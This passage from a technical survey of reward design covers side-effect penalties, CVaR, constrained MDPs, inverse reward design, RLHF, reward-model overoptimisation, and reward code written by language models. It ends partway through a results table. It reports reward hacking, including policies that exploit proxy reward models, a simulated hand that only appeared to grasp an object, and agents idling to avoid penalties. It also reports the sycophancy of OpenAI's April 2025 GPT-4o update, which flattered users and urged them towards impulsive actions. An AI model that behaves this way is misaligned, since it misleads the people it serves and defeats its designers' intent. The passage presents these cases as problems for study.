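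The agent's behaviour also depends on the weight λ. In these grids, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of the auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, which leaves a reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. The researchers used 0.67, but the right value depends on the size of the task reward, so a designer who doubles that reward must also double λ to keep the same behaviour. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance, which a designer would not normally have.

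SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells live, die and spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The benchmark separately measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns, which its reward ignores. Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In static levels, a moderate weight gave a fair compromise, though safety was still poor, and at higher weights the agents tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, the penalty again gave agents a reason to interfere, this time by destroying the spawners.

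Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. A small neural network learned to compress images of the game into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

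| Task | Side effects remaining | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These results are encouraging for a penalty that contains no information about what to protect, but they vary a good deal. In a separate set of runs on the first task, just over half of the side effects remained. In two of the static tasks, the simpler penalty on changed cells left fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation, but its agents earned less reward. Near the spawners, they usually earned nothing. Adding more auxiliary goals made the results worse, for reasons the researchers could not explain. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

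An agent can always avoid a side-effect penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with penalties that a program can check, reports the same problem and calls it the inaction trap. With the reward for completing the task removed and only the penalty kept, success fell to zero in every run. An agent that does act can also avoid the penalty while being inconsiderate. A robot that rushes past people and startles them may leave every state as reachable as before, so it incurs no penalty.

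In recent versions of these penalties, people still make the main choices. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains an agent to change one part of its environment while penalising changes to the rest. The researchers used the starting state as the baseline and chose penalty weights of 2 or 10. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only losses of value. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a target, but a person still has to define a bad outcome and choose the target and the default action.

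### Limiting the worst outcomes

Designers who want a risk-averse agent can train it to maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a courtyard by three routes, each with ten equally likely outcomes.

| Route | Ten returns | Average | Worst 20% (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick path | 10 eight times, 2, −20 | 6.2 | −9 |
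| Slow path | 6 six times, 5 four times | 5.6 | 5 |
| Across the flower bed | 6 ten times | 6.0 | 6 |

The −20 is a collision with a pedestrian. An agent that maximises the average takes the quick path. With α at 20 per cent, only the two worst outcomes count. They average −9 on the quick path and 5 on the slow one, so the slow path is now better. Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a Markovian reward that expresses such a preference in general, so the algorithm has to work with the spread of returns directly. A convenient formula for this is

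$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_c \left( c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - G,\, 0)\big] \right)$$

where *G* is the return. For the quick path, the best value of *c* is 2. Only the collision falls below it, by 22 points on one trip in ten, so the formula gives 2 − 5 × 2.2 = −9. An algorithm can adjust *c* and the policy together during training.

But the best route under CVaR is across the flower bed. The designer didn't include flowers in the reward, so trampling them doesn't affect the return, which is never below 6 on this route. The agent that ignored risk would have left the flowers alone. CVaR protects against rare outcomes that the reward counts as bad, but not against damage that the reward leaves out, even if that damage happens on every trip. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to risk penalties in general.

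Someone also has to choose α. When α is 100 per cent, CVaR is the average. At 90 per cent, the quick path still scores higher than the slow one, about 5.8 to 5.6, but at 80 per cent it scores lower, 5.25 to 5.5. Very small values of α make the agent more cautious, but they also make CVaR hard to estimate, because the worst 1 per cent of a thousand practice trips is only ten trips.

### Capping expected cost

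A constrained Markov decision process keeps the harms separate from the reward. The designer defines one or more cost functions and sets a limit *d_i* on each:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here *J_R* is the expected return and *J_{C_i}* is the expected total of cost *i*. A common training method gives each cost a penalty weight, raising the weight while the cost is above its limit and lowering it while the cost is below. The designer can state a limit such as "no more than two collisions in a hundred trips", which no fixed weight in a single reward can express, without having to decide how many seconds of delay one collision is worth.

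Suppose she limits the robot in the courtyard to two collisions in a hundred trips. The quick path causes a collision on one trip in ten, so the robot may use it for one trip in five. On the other four, the best permitted policy is to trample the flower bed, which causes no collisions and has a higher average return than the slow path. If she adds a limit of zero for trampling flowers, the robot takes the slow path on those four trips. It still takes the quick path on the fifth, because the formula doesn't reward having fewer collisions than the limit allows. A careful person would try to stay below the limit, but the robot causes as many collisions as it is allowed whenever that earns more reward.

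The limit also applies only to the average. Unless the designer defines the cost differently, ten collisions on one trip and none on the next nine count the same as one collision on each of ten trips. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note that listing every constraint is difficult for the same reason as listing every term in a reward. Constraints suit harms that people can name in advance and count, such as hitting pedestrians, so they are a poor way to enforce "common sense".

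### Treating the written reward as evidence

CVaR and constraints both take the designer's list of harms as complete. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and turns that idea into a probability:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\right)$$

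The weights in the written reward are *w̃*, the true weights are *w\**, and *M̃* is the training environment. A robot trained on *w̃* follows some path ξ with features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The formula assigns a written reward a higher probability when this path scores better under the true weights. β (unrelated to the penalty weight above) represents how reliably the designer picks good rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true weights she may have had in mind from the reward she wrote.

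Suppose the designer chooses between two rewards. In training, the first leads the robot along a dirt path, and the second leads it across three squares of grass. The paths are otherwise equal, and β is 1. If grass is truly worth −1 a square, the designer would write the first reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 per cent. If grass is worth +1, that probability is about 5 per cent. If the robot initially considers both values equally likely, then after receiving the first reward it assigns a probability of about 95 per cent to grass being worth −1.

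Suppose the robot later encounters lava, which was absent from the training environment. Neither path crossed any lava, so its value had no effect on how likely the designer was to write either reward. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about its value as it was at the start.

This uncertainty has to affect the robot's plans. If the robot maximised its expected reward, it would simply use the average of the possible weights and ignore how much they differed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and plan for the worst of them at every step:

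$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Some of the sampled weights give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes around it. Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding the same constant to a feature everywhere can change which plan looks safest. If the starting square counts as zero under every set of weights, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using the average behaviour from training as the zero point gave the best results in a preliminary comparison.

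"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated landscape called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Those using inverse reward design still avoided the lava when the designer's reward used the numbers directly. All methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

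### The cost of inferring intent

The inference takes a lot of computation because the robot judges how informative the written reward is by comparing it with every other reward the designer could have written, and it has to solve a separate planning problem to find out what each would have led to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One compares the written reward with only a sample of the alternatives. The other treats the behaviour that the written reward produces as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. Both still require explicit planning, which the researchers describe as a bottleneck in more complex environments.

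The method also makes strong assumptions, namely that the designer almost always picks a reward that works well in training, that her mistakes are random, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can compute. But Booth and colleagues' participants made systematic mistakes, mostly by judging states one at a time. Krakovna and colleagues object in their 2018 paper that the method can't prevent side effects if the reward was already wrong in training. It may even reinforce them. If the trained robot knocked over vases and the designer didn't notice, the method treats the broken vases as evidence that she didn't mind.

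Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* develops this idea by having the robot choose the environment in which it expects the designer's next reward to reduce its uncertainty most. This lets the robot learn that gold is good, but gives the designer more work.

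### What a person still has to specify

| Method | What a person still specifies | Careless behaviour it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalties | The default action, the baseline, the states or goals to preserve, and the weight | Doing nothing, or startling people without leaving a trace |
| CVaR | Every harm, how bad it is, and the fraction of outcomes to guard against | Certain damage that the reward omits |
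| Constrained Markov decision process | Every cost and its limit | Using the whole allowance, or causing unlisted damage |
| Inverse reward design | A reward that works in training, the features, the range of possible true rewards and the designer's reliability | Repeating harm that nobody noticed in training |

Side-effect penalties save the most work, because nobody has to list every vase, lamp and flower bed to protect. They come closest to a general instruction to be careful, but they work by preserving options, and people don't care equally about every option. Constraints let the owner set firm limits on the harms she can name. Inverse reward design helps most with things that were missing from the training environment. For those, the other methods depend on someone having chosen the right costs or baseline.

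A designer could combine these formulas, for example by capping collisions, penalising lost options and planning for the worst case around unfamiliar objects. The combination could still permit a robot to park in a corridor for ten minutes every morning while people wait to get past, unless someone had thought to make blocking people a cost. The robot breaks nothing, the corridor is clear again afterwards, and it did the same in training without anyone objecting. How long it may block people also depends on its task, since they will wait longer for a robot carrying medicine than for one delivering the post.

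## Learning a reward from human comparisons

People often recognise good behaviour that they could not have defined in advance. A robot's owner, for example, may never have thought to write a rule against blocking a corridor, but she would object as soon as she saw the robot do it. Researchers therefore ask people to compare examples of behaviour and train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The agent then trains on the network's output instead of a hand-written formula. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and chatbot developers use it widely.

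Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the version that most later work follows. They wanted a method for tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

### From a choice to a reward

The agent starts by acting at random. The system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. She picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that she can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. The reward model assigns a number to every step, and the totals for the two clips, *S*₁ and *S*₂, give the predicted probability that she prefers the first:

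$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

Suppose the reward model gives a total reward of 2.0 to a clip of a robot carrying a cup smoothly and 0.5 to a clip in which the cup jolts. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers the smooth clip is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to her choice. If she picks the smooth clip, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If she picks the other one, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70. Training adjusts the network to reduce the summed loss over all the comparisons so far. The gradient of the loss with respect to each clip's total reward is about four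 and a half times as large when she makes the less likely choice.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.82 to about 0.79 and keeps the loss from any one mistaken answer below about 3.

Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The improved policy produces new clips, the person compares some of them, and the reward model trains again on the larger set of comparisons. To avoid wasting her time, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and showed her the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

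For a chatbot, people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips, and the reward model scores each response as a whole. Developers often collect the comparisons first, then fit the reward model, then train the policy, instead of doing all three at the same time.

### Backflips and Atari games

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, also includes a reward that the company's researchers spent two hours writing by hand. This reward, which multiplies backward rotation by a weighted sum of height and other quantities, produced a less elegant backflip.

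Christiano and colleagues also used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated cheetah to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the Atari game Enduro to keep level with other cars. They made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

They measured performance more strictly on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, each with a true reward hidden from the agent. Contractors made most of the human comparisons after reading one or two sentences about the task. With 700 comparisons, agents on the robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful to just as useful as comparisons that a program generated from the true reward, depending on the task. Each robotics result with human feedback comes from a single run, though, so small differences mean little.

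Training on the Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which helped the agent learn without anyone designing a shaping term. It beat an agent trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method was cheap enough to use. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and computing cost about $25.

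### Raters who see too little or disagree

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide the problems with RLHF into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could solve it, and fundamental if fully solving it would require a different method.

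The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from this early work at OpenAI. The raters couldn't judge depth from a flat picture, and OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. Casper and colleagues classify such failures as tractable because the raters lacked information that someone could supply.

They consider it a fundamental problem that people misjudge difficult work even when they have all the information. In one study they review, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model. The reward model learns what people approve of, so it can give a confident-sounding answer a higher reward than a hesitant but correct one. Training then makes confident answers more common, whether or not they are correct.

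Raters also disagree. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates between 63 and 77 per cent in three projects that trained language models. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in favour of the blunt answer. It would fit the same gap if every rater were slightly unsure and chose the blunt answer 70 per cent of the time. A policy trained hard on this reward gives everybody the blunt answer, including the 30 per cent who firmly prefer the gentle one.

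A choice between two clips also doesn't show how much better the chosen clip is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 in the 40 per cent of cases where they notice its benefit, and at 0 in the rest. Even by these flawed estimates, the second kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower.

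### Many rewards fit the same choices

Even comparisons from perfect raters don't determine a unique reward. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, the predicted preferences between clips of equal length stay the same, because both totals rise by the same amount. But a robot that can end an episode by delivering its cup gains an extra point for every step it delays. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks, for fear that the endings would reveal the goal.

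Other ambiguities are harder to remove. If every smooth clip the owner saw was also slow, a reward for slowness predicts her choices as well as a reward for smoothness does. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models for language have learned to favour length, particular keywords and agreement with the user, regardless of quality. Casper and colleagues say that some learned rewards can't train a new agent from scratch, even though they worked for the agent that was training while the reward was being learned.

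Errors in the reward model matter more once the policy starts training on it, because the policy moves towards behaviour unlike the clips that the reward model learned from. If people compare only clips from the current policy, features that are rewarded too much become more common and features that are rewarded too little disappear, so people no longer see the alternatives that could have corrected the error.

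### How true reward falls under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised against these proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses from a language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

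They measured how far each method had moved the policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original policy. The true reward, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of α and β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n* sampling, the true reward peaks at *d* = 2, where it has risen by 1, and falls back to its starting value at *d* = 4. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak occurs at about *n* = 147 responses.

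Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 responses and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the true reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on guessing. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-*n* sampling for the same gain, so *d* can't be used to compare the two methods.

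The proxies must have had larger or more systematic errors on the responses that optimisation found, because simple noise wouldn't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the true reward would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy.

Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well.

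How much more data helps was unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain in true reward that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. In their mathematical model, response quality follows a normal distribution, and the best of *m* random draws lies about √(2 ln *m*) standard deviations above the average. Since *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, they can only help to choose the best of that many. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies √log *M* by only 1.41. The formula also suggests that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger allowance mostly gives the policy room to exploit the proxy.

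Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square-root formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak reward for their smallest proxy, but log *M* did almost as well. The evidence that peak reward grows slowly with *M* is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact curve, and neither has been checked against human raters.

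### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Current reward models are much better at spotting a correct answer than at recognising what a particular person wants. Most tests in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) require a reward model to pick the one acceptable response out of four. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 per cent overall, where guessing would give about 25. It scored 98 per cent at judging whether responses stayed on topic, but 66 per cent at judging whether they followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

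*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can choose the response whose style suits a request. Each request suits only one of four responses written in different styles. One request asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose the right response 49 per cent of the time, and the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 scored about 47 per cent. Language models wrote the requests and responses, and people checked only a fifth of the test items, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test. Still, a designer who wants a reward model to respond to "keep it brief" or "be gentle" should not rely on its benchmark score for correctness.

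A reward model with a good benchmark score doesn't always train a good policy either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. The newer benchmark tracks best-of-*n* results more closely, but Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can still train a policy badly if the two were built from different families of language model. Reward models designed for robustness can also fail during training. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the score from one such model, InfoRM, diverged from the policy's actual accuracy on mathematics problems. The score from the paper's own method kept tracking accuracy, but the method improved final accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.5 per cent.

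### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with a flawed mixture of rewards. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it was too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

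OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

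The weights are not public, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher when the ratings have no weight, but the flattering one scores higher once their weight rises above 0.6, even though the main signal has not changed.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release check specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier that if human approval is both the training signal and the test, the two tend to fail together.

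OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later decided to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behaviour problems block a release even when the measured results are good. It kept user ratings, which it still considers useful. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

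### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and penalties

The most direct fix is to keep asking people about the policy's latest behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. With fresh comparisons, a person can mark down such behaviour when it appears. Asking too rarely lets the policy drift into behaviour that the reward model scores unreliably, while asking too often wastes people's time. Fresh comparisons also can't correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

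Designers can also train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, so that an error made by only one model counts for less. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models for this reason. But models trained on the same comparisons can share errors, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that ensembles improve robustness without removing every blind spot a policy could exploit.

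Casper and colleagues note that language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well when they are trained without the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the original policy, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers warn that other training settings might change this.

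A more selective approach is pessimism, which lowers a response's score where the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-*N* sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. Its predictions are poor for unusual responses, so the size of its error serves as a warning. The system then selects the response with the highest value of

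$$\hat r(x, y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x, y)$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, α is the prediction error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of problems with known answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (various reasoning tasks). They trained the small network only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 responses, with the best percentage across all numbers of responses in brackets.

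| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the loss from overoptimisation. In one case, the reward model had ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On the two harder sets, picking the most typical response worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. Much of the benefit on those sets came from relying less on a bad reward model, which doesn't improve the model's judgments.

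A program can check the answers to all of these tasks, so the results may not carry over to tact or caution. The penalty also counts against good but unusual responses, much as worst-case planning made a robot avoid a pot of gold. It has little effect on errors in familiar responses. Flattery is common in ordinary writing, and the users who tested GPT-4o seemed to like it, so a flattering answer could score well on the reward model and receive almost no penalty.

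## Language models that write reward code

A language model can write a reward function as an ordinary program, with named features and weights that people can read and edit. Designers can't inspect a learned reward model this way to find out why it prefers long or flattering answers. The designer describes the task and her preferences in words, and the language model drafts the reward function, which Booth and colleagues' participants had to write by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were sub-optimal.

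### Drafting, training and revising

The language model receives a description of the task, any preferences about how to do it, and usually the parts of the simulator's source code that define the states and actions. It writes several candidate reward programs. The system discards those that don't run, trains a policy on each of the others and scores the policies. It then gives the best program back to the language model, with a record of how training went, and asks for revised versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of this loop, which began with eight programs for a simulated arm that must press a button. The policy trained on the best program succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the worst never did.

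Eureka uses GPT-4 to sample 16 programs a round for five rounds, or 80 per search. The designer supplies the fitness function that scores them, as in the reward design problem. Because a single score doesn't show which part of a program is causing a problem, each program must also report its terms separately. The system records their values at intervals during training and adds them to the next prompt, so the language model can, for example, rescale or replace a term that hardly changes.

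One of the paper's examples is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by moving its fingers away. The revised version corrects this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows. It also adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\,P_{\text{spin}}$$

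As printed, the penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and e^(−5(v − 0.5)) at any higher speed *v*. That gives 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so the hand is barely penalized for spinning the object very fast. A person can find this mistake by reading the program, which is an advantage over a neural network reward. The search corrects a mistake only if the mistake lowers the fitness score.

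Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards beat the task designers' own on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka could try up to 400 programs per task across five searches, and the fitness function that guided these searches also decided which reward was better. The result shows that a language model can find rewards that score well on a measure somebody has already written.

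*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* explains that Text2Reward, another system from 2023, works from a hand-written summary of the environment instead of its source code. In one version, a person watches videos of the trained policy and types comments, which the language model uses to revise the program. This version needs no fitness function, but a person has to watch every attempt.

### A safety instruction for a real robot

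*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for robots that train in simulation and then work in the real world. A policy can often raise its simulation score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to drop terms that discourage this, such as a penalty on motor torque. Suppose one program for the glass robot penalises jerky movement and its policy delivers 90 glasses, while another omits the penalty and its policy delivers 95. If the fitness function counts only deliveries, the search keeps the second program.

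The designer could add a penalty after the search, but she would have to choose the term and its weight herself, and too large a weight can make the robot overly cautious. DrEureka instead adds a safety instruction to the language model's prompt. The instruction is to include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable features of the task, so that the model can balance them against the rest of the reward from the start.

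The instruction changes the programs the language model writes, but the search still ranks them by their task score in simulation. The search therefore selects a program with weak safety terms if its policy scores highest in the batch.

DrEureka also prepares the policy for physical conditions that the simulator gets wrong. It varies one property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the first policy still works. The language model then chooses which properties to vary during further training, and by how much.

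On a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, policies trained this way moved 34 per cent faster and travelled 20 per cent farther than policies trained with a reward and variations designed by humans. The best policy for a robot hand turned a cube nearly 300 per cent more times in a fixed period than the human-designed one. The Go1 also learned to balance on a yoga ball for minutes at a time.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the safety instruction, because DrEureka changed the physical variations as well as the reward. Speed, distance and rotations are also poor measures of gentleness. Ma and colleagues conclude from separate tests that all of DrEureka's components are essential for producing effective rewards with safety terms. But they could not tell in simulation which final policy was best, so they tried several on the real robots.

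### One reward for the order of subtasks, another for their execution

Preferences about long tasks often concern both the order of the steps and the way to carry out each one. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, give the language model a separate reward to write for each. Their agents have two policies. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask, such as "fetch a medical kit", and a low-level policy chooses the individual movements until the subtask is finished. The two policies train on

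$$r_H(o^-, s, o) = r_{\text{task}}(s, o) + \tilde r_H(o^-, s, o)$$

$$r_L(s, o, a) = r_{\text{sub}}(s, o, a) + \tilde r_L(s, o, a)$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the movement, *o* the current subtask and *o*⁻ the previous one. The rewards for finishing the task and the subtask, *r*_task and *r*_sub, already exist. The language model writes the terms marked with a tilde, which encode the preferences.

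An ordinary, or flat, reward depends only on *s* and *a*. Suppose a rescue robot has to finish delivering one type of supply before it switches to the other, and that one food parcel and one medical kit are left. It should fetch the food parcel next if its last delivery was food, and the medical kit if its last delivery was a kit. The map is the same in both cases, so a flat reward has to score each action the same way in both. The two-level reward can score them differently because it also depends on *o*⁻, which is another example of adding memory to a state that lacks it.

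A flat reward can still make the right behaviour optimal in some environments. The example map in Qian and colleagues' prompts starts with two supplies of each type. After the first delivery, the agent should finish the type with fewer left, so a flat reward could give a bonus for fetching that type. The bonus would stop working if the map started with unequal numbers. The researchers' hand-written flat reward for this task never produced a policy that fully followed the rule.

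### Three simulated tasks

The method gives GPT-4o a description of the task, the code that defines the states, the list of subtasks and the preference. GPT-4o first writes eight low-level reward programs. The method removes any that fail to compile or refer to variables that don't exist, trains a policy on each of the rest, and keeps the policies that complete their subtasks. It then repeats the process with eight high-level reward programs. Unlike Eureka, it doesn't revise the programs or use a fitness function to choose among them. The researchers ran the whole process three times, which gave 24 candidates for each configuration, and did the same for flat rewards.

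In Rescue World, the robot delivers food and medical supplies, finishes one type before switching, and avoids danger zones while carrying something. In iTHOR, a simulated household, it moves apples and eggs to a sink, alternates between them, and keeps away from a stool when handling an egg. In Kitchen, it must make a salad, chopping the tomato, onion and lettuce in that order. Fixed controllers handle the movements there, so there is no low-level preference to learn.

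The table shows the percentage of policies that reached expert level, the highest possible score for following a preference. For the two kinds of generated reward, it includes only candidates whose policies completed the task.

| Preference | Task reward only | Flat rewards | Two-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type first | 20.0 | 12.5 | 76.9 |
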